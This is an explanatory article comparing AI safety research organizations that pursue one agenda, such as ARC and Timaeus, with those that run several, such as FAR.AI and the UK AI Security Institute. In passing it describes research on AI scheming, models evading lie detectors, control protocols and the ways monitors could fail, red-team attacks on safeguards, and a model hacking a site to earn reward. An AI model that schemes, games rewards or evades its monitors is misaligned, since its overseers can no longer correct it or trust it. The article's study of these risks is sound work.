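# Single-agenda and multi-agenda AI safety research organizations

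## What counts as one research agenda, and which organizations have one or several

AI safety research organizations study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm that their makers did not intend. They include charities, companies and government institutes, and some spread their work more widely than others. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit theoretical group in Berkeley, California, puts almost all its effort into one idea about how to explain the behaviour of neural networks. FAR.AI, also a non-profit, runs several lines of research at once. Concentrating may let a group develop a hard idea further, but a group with several lines of research has others to continue if one fails. Public evidence on which form does better consists mostly of case histories and organizations' own accounts, so comparing them takes considerable judgement.

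A research agenda is a set of connected questions and methods, with a stated reason why success would make AI safer. Each agenda depends on a bet, an uncertain claim that must be true for the agenda to succeed. For example, researchers who try to catch a misbehaving model by reading its written reasoning are betting that the reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing.

In a single-agenda organization, most research staff would lose the reason for their work if one bet failed. A multi-agenda organization runs several agendas under one leadership and budget, and their bets can fail separately. A portfolio is a set of agendas chosen together so that the failure of one does not cause the rest to fail. An organization, a funder or a whole field can hold a portfolio. Rebalancing means moving people, money or computing power from one agenda to another as evidence comes in. In a pivot, an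 organization replaces its main agenda with another. In a spin-out, a team leaves its parent organization to form a separate one.

### How many agendas there are, and how many people work on them

Agendas and organizations do not match one to one. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual catalogue of the field, sorts a year of technical work into about 70 agendas, most of which span several papers and organizations. The work in an agenda can be linked by similar methods, similar aims, or just a circle of collaborators around a leader. Arb Research considers the work on circuits at the AI company Anthropic very coherent. It also lists "iterative alignment", the industry's everyday practice of adjusting a model until its outputs look right, though this work has no leader and its practitioners hardly think of it as an agenda.

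Most of these agendas are small. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering neural networks and 30 to 60 on testing models for scheming, meaning AI that covertly pursues its own aims. It estimates 10 to 50 for learning dynamics, the area in which the non-profit Timaeus works, and 1 to 10 for heuristic explanations, ARC's agenda. Eighteen agendas have upper estimates of ten or fewer, and one attempt at a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents has three. Whether an agenda that small continues can depend on a single organization's decision to hire or to stop.

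The figures are rough because Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and let the same people appear under several agendas. AE Studio pointed out that three titles in the entry on its work did not exist, and the entry now lists real ones. Double counting inflates the totals, and the low ends of the estimates add up to more than a thousand people, even without iterative alignment. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), which counts by organization, estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. One commenter thought this analysis had missed dozens of organizations and was probably well short of the true number. Arb's estimates are precise enough to distinguish an agenda of five people from one of a hundred, but not one of twenty from one of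 forty.

### Focus on a problem, a toolkit or a hypothesis

People call an organization focused when it concentrates on one problem, one toolkit, or one hypothesis. The difference matters because each kind of focus can fail in its own way.

Apollo Research focuses on a problem, scheming, and addresses it with several methods. According to its *About Apollo*, some of the most dangerous risks from AI come from scheming. In 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before release and published evidence that leading models can scheme when a situation invites it. In 2025 it worked with OpenAI to study whether training can reduce the behaviour. It now also advises governments and sells a tool that monitors AI coding agents. If one of these methods disappoints, Apollo can still work on scheming with the others.

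Goodfire, a San Francisco company, has a toolkit for mechanistic interpretability. This is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations, which no programmer wrote by hand. People often compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, a comparison that *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes from an early paper on the subject. If mechanistic interpretability worked well, engineers could find out why a model misbehaves and perhaps anticipate misbehaviour they have not yet seen.

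Goodfire wants to use this understanding to debug and shape AI "like software", and to extract knowledge that models learned in training. The company uses more than one tool. Several of its staff helped develop the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Goodfire has more recently argued that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed.

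ARC and Timaeus each have a hypothesis, which, unlike a problem or a toolkit, can turn out to be false.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) agenda concerns heuristic explanations, its term for formal but unproved accounts of why a network behaves as it does that are precise enough to predict its behaviour. Mathematicians reason similarly when they estimate how often a large random number is prime without testing any numbers. ARC is trying to predict a network's outputs better than running it on random inputs would, which would help most with failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them.

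Timaeus builds on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe founded. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The theory links the geometry of the loss (roughly, how far the weights can move in various directions before the error rises) to what the model has learned. Timaeus hopes to understand how training data and a model's design determine its behaviour in new situations, according to a 2025 grant record from the foundation Good Ventures.

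The theoretical character of this work sets ARC apart even among specialists. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a two-week visit, reports that ARC had a reputation for being unusually abstract compared with fields such as mechanistic interpretability. But how abstract an organization's research is doesn't determine how many agendas it has, since an organization could pursue four unrelated theoretical agendas or only one practical engineering method.

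### A test for six organizations

Such different organizations can be compared by asking which finding would leave most of an organization's research staff without a reason for their work. The finding has to leave the general danger from AI in place, because proof that advanced AI is harmless would remove the reason for every organization's work and so would be useless for comparing them.

| Organization | Founded | Legal form | Latest known size | Stated agendas |
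|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2021 | Non-profit | 1–10 full-time equivalents on its agenda (2025) | Heuristic explanations |
| Timaeus | 2023 | Non-profit | About 20 (2026) | Two main programmes, both applying singular learning theory |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Public benefit corporation | About 40, or 51–200 (2026) | Interpretability, for understanding and designing models |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Public benefit corporation | — | Science of scheming, evaluations, agent monitoring, governance |
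| FAR.AI | 2022 | Non-profit | — | A portfolio, including lie detection and attacks on safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2023 | Government institute | — | Control, debate, theoretical guarantees, several kinds of evaluation |

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Some of the sizes are more reliable than others. ARC's is Arb Research's estimate of how many people work on the agenda, used because nearly all of them work at or near ARC. It may already be too low, because ARC planned in 2026 to grow quickly. Goodfire has two figures because job-listing sites disagree. TrueUp lists 40 employees, while Simplify gives a range that starts at 51.

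The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is the clearest example of an organization with one research agenda. Its work depends on two hypotheses, which its founder Paul Christiano, who returned as executive director in 2026, sets out in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, including the behaviour of a network with trillions of weights. He thinks this is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, so if training can produce a complicated behaviour, a similar automatic search can also find an explanation for it. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. If someone showed convincingly that explanations are vastly harder to find than the behaviours they explain, ARC's researchers would have some interesting mathematics but no way to use it to make AI safer. ARC more or less concedes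 this in its published plans, which are to keep working on problems of this sort until it grows "more pessimistic about tractability" or becomes large enough to branch out.

The number of agendas an organization has can change. ARC used to have a team that evaluated AI models for dangerous capabilities, and its work would not have been affected if ARC's theory had failed. That team is now a separate organization, METR.

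Timaeus is similar to ARC. It has two main programmes, which Timaeus (2026) calls spectroscopy and patterning. Spectroscopy infers a network's internal structure from its weights. Patterning does the reverse, choosing training data to produce a desired structure. Patterning needs the signal that spectroscopy measures, and both depend on the same statistical sampling methods, which the organization describes as the backbone of everything it does. One programme could still fail while the other continued, so they are nominally two agendas. But most of the staff would be in the same position as ARC's if the geometry around a large trained model turned out to reveal little about how the model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, or if nobody could measure that geometry reliably at the size of commercial systems. Timaeus does some work on immediate safety problems, such as correcting biases in the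 models that score other models' answers during training, but it presents this too as an application of the theory.

Goodfire's bet would fail only on a much broader finding, that no practical way of looking inside a network yields understanding worth having. This is harder to show than the failure of sparse autoencoders or any other single method, which would not be enough. Partial results would also keep coming in the meantime, so an organization with a toolkit of methods may never learn clearly whether its bet has failed. Whether Goodfire is a single-agenda organization then depends on how one words the bet. If the bet is "the insides of neural networks are intelligible enough to be useful", nearly all the research staff depend on it, and Goodfire belongs with ARC and Timaeus, though its bet is safer than theirs.

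Apollo Research would lose its central purpose if scheming turned out not to arise in advanced models, or if an easy change to training permanently removed it. Some of its work would still be useful. Its monitoring tool watches for dangerous actions by coding agents, which can delete a database through incompetence alone, and governments would still want advice on other ways people could lose control of AI systems. Apollo's agenda is also unusual in that losing its purpose this way would be good news, since the danger it studies would be gone.

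A similarly narrow finding would not leave FAR.AI without research to do. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, and his colleague Chris Cundy have studied whether using lie detectors in training teaches a model to be honest or to evade the detector. Other FAR.AI researchers attack the safeguards that companies put around their models. Those attacks would still find real weaknesses even if lie detection proved useless.

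The UK AI Security Institute covers a still wider range of research. Arb Research lists it under control, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to subvert its overseers, and under debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth more easily. Its researchers also look for proofs that a safety process would work given enough data and computing power, and they test models for the ability to copy themselves or hide what they can do. The institute also funds some work at other organizations, including Timaeus.

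Of the six, ARC and Timaeus therefore have the narrowest research, FAR.AI and the institute have the broadest, and Goodfire and Apollo Research fall somewhere in between. The exact placement is debatable because it relies on self-descriptions, and organizations have reasons to look coherent to recruits and versatile to funders.

An organization with a broad mission may also have projects that all rest on one assumption. These projects are correlated bets, meaning they tend to succeed or fail together, and Christiano argues that most current alignment research is correlated in this way. Much of it tries to adjust training so that models generalize well. He thinks all such work could fail at once if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers set up the details. Monitoring and control methods may all fail for a different reason, when people can no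 longer recognize a malicious action even after someone points it out. Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

The percentage is Christiano's guess, and he runs an organization that presents itself as the backup plan. He also admits that nobody knows when the breakdown would happen. Still, his reasoning applies directly to the organizations at the broad end of the table. Control and debate have separate literatures and largely separate researchers, but both at some stage need a judge who can tell good behaviour from bad with the help available. If that became impossible for the most capable models, the UK AI Security Institute's work on both agendas would fail for the same reason. Its tests for self-replication could continue, because an examiner can check whether a model has copied itself.

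## The case for building an organization around one bet

Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, although he thought the organization would probably fall short of its main goals. In *Returning to ARC*, he explains why he passed up more urgent work for what he calls an ambitious bet, and he puts numbers on most of his reasons.

The case for committing an organization to one bet has four premises. Some problems can only be solved through years of cumulative work. Urgent tasks displace that work, so few people do it. A narrow organization can state what would prove it wrong. Finally, a small chance of a large gain can justify an organization's full commitment. Christiano mostly assumes the need for cumulative work, and other ARC writings give better evidence for it.

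### ARC's two bets

Christiano supports ARC's first bet, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, with examples from outside AI. Suppose someone simulates billiard balls bouncing around a table and finds that the balls unexpectedly gather at one end. *Returning to ARC* points out that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the dynamics well enough to predict what happens. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this expectation the "no coincidence principle".

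Neural networks are so far an exception. Testing the language model GPT-5.6 on random mathematics problems shows how often it solves them, but nobody can work out that rate from the model's internal arithmetic. Christiano thinks such networks are more complicated than billiard balls but not different in kind.

The second bet, to which he gives less than even odds, is about how hard it is to find explanations. His grounds for optimism are that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the automatic procedure that trains neural networks, now finds far more complicated patterns, and ARC is betting that automatic explanation can keep pace.

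ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns these ideas into a mathematical conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output, such as how often it does something catastrophic, is to run it on n random inputs and average the results. The expected squared error is then V/n, where V is the variance of the output across inputs. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets an algorithm do at least as well in about the same computing time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It must also be accurate on average over many randomly chosen questions, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer to one of them.

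That version of the conjecture covers only the first bet, since it doesn't require that anyone can find the explanation. A second version, called "train and explain", adds that finding the explanation takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If the two times were equal, a developer would pay twice as much for a model with an explanation as for the model alone, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

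A simple example shows how much an explanation could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to see it. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. Real networks have much more complicated structure. ARC expects that people will often be unable to read its explanations and that only an algorithm can use them.

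### Why the work takes years and a dedicated group

The parts of ARC's plan depend on one another. In a 2026 overview from ARC, a researcher writing in a personal capacity lists what the plan needs. ARC must be able to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights, detect new structure as training adds it, and handle real-world data, which follows no neat formula. It must also define the behaviour it wants to reward. The researcher thinks ARC has neglected this definition more than any other part of the agenda, and expects it to be years before anyone can test ideas about it with ARC's tools.

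Only some of this research has to happen inside one organization. The overview calls the work on estimators "extremely parallelizable", because ARC can ask one academic to study transformers (the design behind most language models) and another to study a different kind of computation. The problem of real-world data still requires too much background to give to outsiders. Deciding what to align a model to requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the wider field, and few people have both. A dedicated group is therefore most useful for problems that nobody has yet stated clearly enough for outsiders to work on.

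Universities may be poor places for such a group. In an interview with the National Academies, Anastasia Gamick, who helps start scientific organizations, quotes the Nobel laureate Eric Betzig's complaint that in academia "single-minded focus is rarely possible" and staff turnover is high. Betzig was describing a live tissue imaging project that needed a lot of hardware and computing power, and Gamick calls it an extreme case. His complaint probably applies less to theory, since university mathematicians sometimes spend years on one problem.

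### Why so few people do it

Christiano argues for starting now. He sees a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down, in which case current safety research will only have bought time for someone to develop another approach. In *Returning to ARC*, he expects that time to be months or years, and he puts the chance of delaying uncontrollable AI by four years below 50 percent.

Christiano also expects people to use that time badly. Immediate threats would take up most of their attention. AI systems would speed up many tasks, but they might still produce "slop" on strategy and new concepts that looks good only in the short term. He therefore wants researchers to do some of the thinking beforehand, while they have time.

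Christiano doubts that researchers would learn much if they instead waited to see how current methods fail. He gives the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to earn reward in training. In his view, a model trying to take over the US government would involve no new idea, only the same behaviour in a more capable system. He also says that his 2016 description of what he expected transformative AI to look like fits the AI of 2026 well, and that he expects even less to change before AI is broadly superhuman.

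Arb Research's estimate that 1 to 10 full-time equivalents work on heuristic explanations supports the claim that few people do this work, but it doesn't show that more people should. Other researchers may have looked at the problem and judged it hopeless, or thought their own work more useful.

Christiano's commitments show how strongly urgent work competes with ARC's research for his time. When he returned to ARC, he was still spending one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. Five weeks later he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, where he sits on the committee that oversees safety. He explains in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he now sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He still heads ARC, and an organization with one agenda can keep the rest of its staff on that agenda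 even when its head takes on other work.

If AI advances very fast, however, there may be no time for years of cumulative work. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one in three chance that a superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year. ARC is responding mainly by trying to automate its own work. Its researchers already use AI heavily, and in August it was hiring someone to speed this up. Patel also reports Christiano's hope that AI systems will solve alignment during a period of very fast progress. That would make early human work less valuable, though Christiano argued in August that it would not make preparation irrelevant.

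### What would prove ARC wrong

Christiano calls ARC's current work "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". In *Returning to ARC* he writes that if the bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027.

In a comment under the post, he says ARC is prepared to give up on a method if it doesn't scale as well as training does. Suppose a larger model takes ten times as much computing power to train as a smaller one, but a thousand times as much to explain. The method might work on small networks, but it would take too much computing power for developers to ever use it on the largest ones.

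ARC can start testing this long before it can explain a commercial model. On a small network, researchers can give their estimator and random sampling the same computing time and see which comes closer to the true average. Some results are already overdue, according to ARC's overview. The group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The overview says continued failure to find good small examples "will be a huge red flag".

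The first bet is much harder to refute than the second. If an estimator does worse than sampling even with an explanation, ARC concludes that the explanation was incomplete, so no single failure can show that a good one doesn't exist. ARC also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates deduced from structure, so people can disagree about what counts as a success. Researchers can test the second bet by measuring how the work of finding explanations grows with the size of the network.

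Even so, Christiano has promised only to drop methods that scale badly. ARC could drop several, one after another, and still believe that the next would work. In his post, he names no result or date that would lead ARC to abandon the whole agenda.

### A small chance of a large gain

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. *Returning to ARC* defines these goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, doing this for models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about a model's behaviour that random testing cannot. He believes success would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover. Counting some smaller benefits as well, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years reduces this risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

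The reduction in this example is 0.4 percentage points, which is 2% of the original 20% risk. Out of a thousand worlds that each faced the original risk, takeover would happen in about 196 instead of 200.

If the whole 2% reduction in risk came from the 10% chance of reaching the ambitious goals, ARC's work would have to remove a fifth of the risk in the cases where it succeeded, because 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. A fifth may seem low for a breakthrough that Christiano expects to be transformative because it counts only ARC's share of the credit. He says only that ARC's work now makes success significantly more likely, and other people might otherwise have found the explanations later.

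Removing 2% of the risk would be an extraordinary result for a group as small as ARC, but the argument for full commitment depends just as much on the work being cumulative. If half the staff had half the chance of success, ARC could sensibly put the other half on something safer. But if the benefits come only when several difficult parts work together, half the staff may have much less than half the chance, and concentrating is better.

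All these numbers are the director's own judgements, from a post that is also a recruitment notice. Christiano doesn't show a calculation behind the 10%, and if he is too optimistic, the expected gain shrinks in proportion. If the chance were 1% and everything else stayed the same, the risk would fall from 20% to 19.96%. He does acknowledge that his preference for ARC's approach over other ambitious interpretability work is "my own biased view".

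Christiano's estimate for existing methods could instead be too optimistic. One commenter on the post argued that current alignment techniques are mostly reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that none of them has a real chance of working on much more capable systems. If the commenter is right, the chance of a breakdown is far above 20 to 30 percent, and the world needs a backup plan more than Christiano thinks.

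Christiano raises a more serious objection in the comments. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work all the way to broadly superhuman AI, but takeover happens anyway because developers apply them badly. He calls the opportunity to push those methods harder "one of the main arguments against" working on a project like ARC. Suppose that half of a 20% risk came from bad implementation. A group that prevented one in 25 of those failures would reduce the risk by 0.4 percentage points, as much as Christiano expects from ARC, without needing new mathematics.

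He thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding of AI systems, with "a bit of effort" for the most promising new methods, and he doesn't claim that most researchers should follow him. He also argues that if every project of ARC's size were as promising, some of the gambles would succeed. So his argument supports a few organizations like ARC, and it would weaken as more people joined them.

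Good explanations also might not make AI safe. A scheming model may behave perfectly in training, so the part of it that schemes contributes nothing to its measured performance. A search for explanations of good performance could easily miss that part. In the discussion around David Matolcsi's critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one participant could not see how ARC would direct its search to scheming without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details. A commenter who had since returned to ARC replied that the group had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.

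Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that no explanation of a model can settle what its users really want, because that depends on people and circumstances outside the model. Christiano accepts that some philosophical work remains. He hopes, more modestly, to estimate how likely it is that something would look "horribly wrong" if people investigated a model's actions, and to see that estimate rise sharply when the model begins a takeover attempt. This approach would still miss a takeover that no investigation could uncover.

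### Organizations that plan their own end

Researchers can keep believing in a bet after the evidence turns against it, especially when they gave up other work to pursue it and are the ones who judge whether it has failed. One remedy is to set an end date at the start. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) proposed that the US government fund independent organizations that would each work on a single scientific or technical problem. Each would receive $25–75 million over five to seven years, employ a full-time team like a start-up's and have clear end points from the beginning. Funders would renew one only in exceptional cases, when it could show that an extension would be as valuable as the original investment. The fixed term was meant to prevent "mission creep and organizational aging".

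Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to put the idea into practice. By April 2026 it had launched ten of these organizations in the United States and, with support from the British research funding agency ARIA, its first two in Britain (ARIA, 2026). Their products include tools for mapping the brain and software for checking mathematical proofs. In FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, a December 2025 interview, Marblestone reports that they have improved the cost-performance of measuring proteins 27-fold. Rodriques says in the same interview that the model is "still an experiment". He also thinks founders should adapt it, and doesn't object to a mission that needs three separate projects.

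Convergent Research at first copied the fixed numerical goals that DARPA, the US defence research agency, writes into its contracts. But Marblestone and Gamick write in *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* that nobody could predict the right goals years ahead. Teams now keep one clear long-term aim and revise their short-term goals several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, where they check whether the project's basic premise still holds and may abandon it early.

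ARC resembles these organizations in its size and its single technical goal, but its work is much less predictable. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Mid-Scale Science* quotes Convergent's definition, under which these organizations pursue measurable milestones "rather than open-ended, basic research". Convergent Research's *Get involved* lists working directly on a field's biggest intellectual challenge as a common mistake in proposals, and explaining how neural networks work is arguably such a challenge. ARC could still adopt the go/no-go points and copy the small "seedling" projects that Gamick described to the National Academies, in which a few people test the most basic assumptions before a full team starts work. ARC's unsolved small examples would be natural candidates for seedlings.

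Basic research can have a fixed term too, if the term is long enough. Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, decided to give each of its research areas 15 years and to start a new one every five years. *Looking back and looking forward at Janelia* (2019) says the easiest course would have been to defend its lead in its two existing areas, so even success can keep an organization on the same subject for too long. ARC probably can't wait 15 years to review its bet. Christiano thinks AI research could become fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years, and the review would have to happen well before then to matter.

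## The case for running several agendas in one organization

A single-agenda organization has to choose its agenda before anyone knows which agendas will succeed. Multi-agenda organizations try to delay that choice by running several agendas on a small scale, then moving people to the ones that do well and dropping the others. When an agenda fails, the organization loses some months of work, but the staff can join another project without leaving.

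Trying several ideas before committing to one can raise an organization's chance of success. Suppose an organization has ten person-years for research and five ideas, each with an independent 10% chance of being right. A right idea always becomes a working method after ten person-years of work, and half the time after five. If the organization puts everything into one idea, its chance of success is 10%. Suppose it instead spends one person-year testing each idea, and the tests reliably identify any that are right. There is a 41% chance that at least one is, and the remaining five person-years are enough to make it work half the time, so the overall chance of success is about 20%.

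The result assumes that a short trial can identify a good idea and that half the effort gives half the chance of success. ARC's case for concentration contradicts the second assumption, because the parts of its plan are useful only together.

### FAR.AI's original model

FAR.AI launched in July 2022 as the Fund for Alignment Research, offering "a technical team as a service". It recruited and managed engineers who worked on individual researchers' agendas, at no charge to the researchers. The first researchers it supported were its own four leaders, three of them still doctoral students, and it was trying out the same arrangement with two university laboratories.

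Adam Gleave, one of the four, explained the reasoning later that year. He saw a few agendas with large teams, mostly in interpretability and in training models on human feedback, and many different ones with one to three people each. He agreed that the big organizations benefited from focusing on their own agendas, but he thought many valuable ideas were being neglected for lack of institutional support. The fund would lend engineers to a wide range of these ideas and invest more in those that worked.

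Gleave's evidence was that researchers wanted the engineers. This shows a shortage of help, but the agendas could still have been small because they were unpromising.

The trials were cheap. The fund offered research engineers contracts of 6 to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, so six months of full-time work cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000. The smallest budget that Rodriques and Marblestone proposed for a focused research organization, $25 million, would pay for more than 200 six-month contracts. Computing, management and the lead researcher's time would add to the cost, but several projects can share computing and management.

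By December 2023, FAR.AI was doing most of its research in-house. In *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), it contrasted its "diverse portfolio of projects" with other AI safety labs that bet on a single direction. Its three research areas were robustness, including whether very capable systems will still be vulnerable to malicious inputs; value alignment, which involved learning what people want from their feedback; and model evaluation. FAR.AI looked for agendas that were too large for individual academics and did not suit companies' interests. It also ran a computing cluster that partner organizations could use.

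### What five researchers can test

FAR.AI had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff at the time, and only five were technical. That is fewer than two technical staff per research area, and one of those areas, model evaluation, included both testing models from the outside and interpreting their internal workings.

Trials this small could easily miss a right idea. If they miss it half the time, the chance of success in the example above falls from 20% to about 11%, hardly better than picking one idea without a trial. The chance falls further if wrong ideas sometimes look right.

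The staff count understates the effort because FAR.AI often worked with outside researchers. Together they produced 13 papers in about a year and a half. But a paper can show that a method works on one model without showing whether the agenda behind it would make much more capable AI safer.

Small trials also suit some research better than others. *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024) describes an attack on the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4o that researchers thought of one morning and had working by evening, whereas nobody could test ARC's conjectures in a day. An organization that expands whatever does well in short trials will tend to collect agendas with quick results, and may pass over slower ones that were worth more. FAR.AI is fairly open about its preference, and its 2026 job notice for a *Research Lead* describes the post as a poor fit for people who prize intellectual elegance over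 impact.

The shortage of people has eased since 2023. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 technical staff and three research teams to 30 staff and five teams, according to another notice, *Head of Engineering (Research)*. That is five or six people per team, counting shared engineers, which is within the range Arb Research estimated for ARC's entire agenda. A broad organization can therefore give each agenda as many people as a small specialist has, if it raises enough money.

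### From many early agendas to fewer finished ones

FAR.AI has regrouped its research several times.

| Date | Research areas FAR.AI named |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Reward and imitation learning; natural language processing; adversarial robustness |
| December 2023 | Robustness; value alignment; model evaluation |
| Early 2026 | Deception; evaluation and red-teaming; robustness; explainability |
| November 2026 | Security and red-teaming; deception |

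FAR.AI does red-teaming for several AI developers, which means it attacks their systems to find weaknesses before real attackers do. It also leads a consortium building tests for the EU AI Office to check whether models could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It lists its work on training models with lie detectors under deception. FAR.AI still calls all this a diverse portfolio on its *Research* page.

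Gleave's argument for breadth has also changed since 2022. In *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a late 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he says that for an idea to be used, someone has to invent a method, build a research field around it, prove it at scale and persuade companies to adopt it, and sometimes governments have to require it. He agrees that organizations with one niche can be "much more focused", but says that often nobody takes up the results they pass on. FAR.AI therefore tries to cover all of these steps.

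Its work on lie detectors is an example. The method seemed to work on a small scale, so the researchers planned to try it on the largest open-weight models and look for ways to break it. If it held up, they would release more honest versions of those models, then ask developers and eventually governments to treat the method as the minimum standard.

In 2022 breadth meant helping many ideas at an early stage, and by 2025 it also meant taking a few of them through every stage. A single-agenda organization could take its one agenda through every stage, so Gleave's newer argument is a stronger case for doing more kinds of work than for pursuing more agendas. He also doesn't insist on keeping all the work in one organization. He would consider spinning out FAR.AI's events, and he would like more competitors so that FAR.AI could do less.

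FAR.AI always said it would concentrate on whatever worked, so the shorter list of headings may be the result of that plan. But the organization may also have drifted towards what clients and funders want.

FAR.AI seems to have learned from the results of its interpretability work. Its researchers worked out most of how a network plans its moves in a puzzle game. Gleave says in the interview that the answer was a mess, and that he is now sceptical that researchers can reverse-engineer large models into something simple. He thinks much simpler tools have proved more useful in practice, such as probes, small statistical models used to read one property from a network's internal activity. FAR.AI's deception team uses probes, and in 2026 the organization was looking for someone to lead a new applied interpretability team.

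Value alignment is harder to explain this way. FAR.AI had an early success in this area with a method for training models on written feedback, which needed less data than the standard method. Yet none of the four research highlights in its 2024 review came from this area, and FAR.AI no longer lists it on its research page and gives no reason there. Companies may have taken over the work, which would make it a poor choice for a non-profit that looks for topics companies neglect.

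Clients probably have more influence than they used to. According to the notice for a research lead, what counts is whether AI labs and governments "actually change how they act". By that measure, even a sound agenda will do badly if no company or government can use it yet. *From Discovery to Deployment*, a newsletter from early 2026, reports that FAR.AI was also looking for supporters outside the usual AI safety funders.

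However, the timing suggests that government contracts did not start the shift. FAR.AI was already hiring engineers to attack AI systems in 2022, and value alignment was missing from its highlights about a year before it announced the European contract.

Gleave's own explanation is that the dangers changed. He writes in the newsletter that in 2025 people used language models to plan terrorism and carry out state-sponsored cyberattacks, and that AI agents became more deceptive as companies deployed them widely. FAR.AI could have changed agendas for this reason even if its earlier ones were going well.

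Before each trial, FAR.AI could publish the result that would make it expand or stop the agenda, and afterwards list what it dropped and why, which would help to distinguish these explanations. If it chooses agendas based on trial results, it should sometimes continue a promising one that has no client and turn down paid testing that no longer teaches it anything. If it is following client demand instead, staff will tend to switch agendas soon after a contract arrives, whatever the trials have shown.

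The narrowing may also be temporary. FAR.AI is advertising for research leads in five areas, including AI persuasion and the supervision of models more capable than their supervisors. The notice also offers a "Bring Your Own Agenda" track for senior researchers with plans outside those areas. FAR.AI also announced a new division for technical governance in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). If it fills these posts, its research will be broader than it was in 2023.

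### Preparing for easy and hard versions of the problem

FAR.AI originally argued that nobody knows which method will work, while the AI company Anthropic started from uncertainty about how hard the problem is. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main remaining dangers are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate one, AI could cause a catastrophe, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

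The most useful research depends on how hard the safety problem is. If it is fairly easy, better training methods would matter most. In the harder intermediate cases, Anthropic thought mechanistic interpretability might be the most promising approach. In the pessimistic scenario, where safety methods fail, the most valuable result would be convincing evidence of that failure, which could persuade governments and others to stop development.

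Anthropic also gave a reason to run some of these agendas together. If a model passes every test, however hard, its training methods may have worked, or the model may be deceiving its testers. Anthropic thought that interpretability might make it possible to tell these cases apart, but that this would be very hard with most other approaches. If so, an organization that worked only on training would not know whether it had succeeded. Two organizations could divide the work, but the one studying the model would need access to its internals, which companies often keep private.

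An organization with several agendas can pursue some that are unlikely to succeed. In March 2023, Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "a big, risky bet" and said it would change direction if other work looked more promising. It also expected to adjust its resources rapidly as it learned which scenario was the real one. The statement was still on its website in July 2026, but that is not evidence that Anthropic moved people or computing power as it had said it would.

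The pessimistic part of Anthropic's plan is the least certain to be carried out because it conflicts with the company's commercial interest. If safety turned out to be unachievable, Anthropic would have to campaign against developing the kind of product it sells. Even if its researchers found evidence of this, the company's leaders would still have to act on it.

### Many shots on goal

AE Studio is a software consultancy that began alignment research after working on brain-computer interfaces. In *The Neglected Approaches Approach* (December 2023), it argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the possible solutions. It therefore proposed to try many ideas that others had overlooked, even if each would probably fail.

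A short calculation supported the plan. If each of n neglected approaches has an independent probability p of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is about 63% for 100 approaches and over 99% for 1,000.

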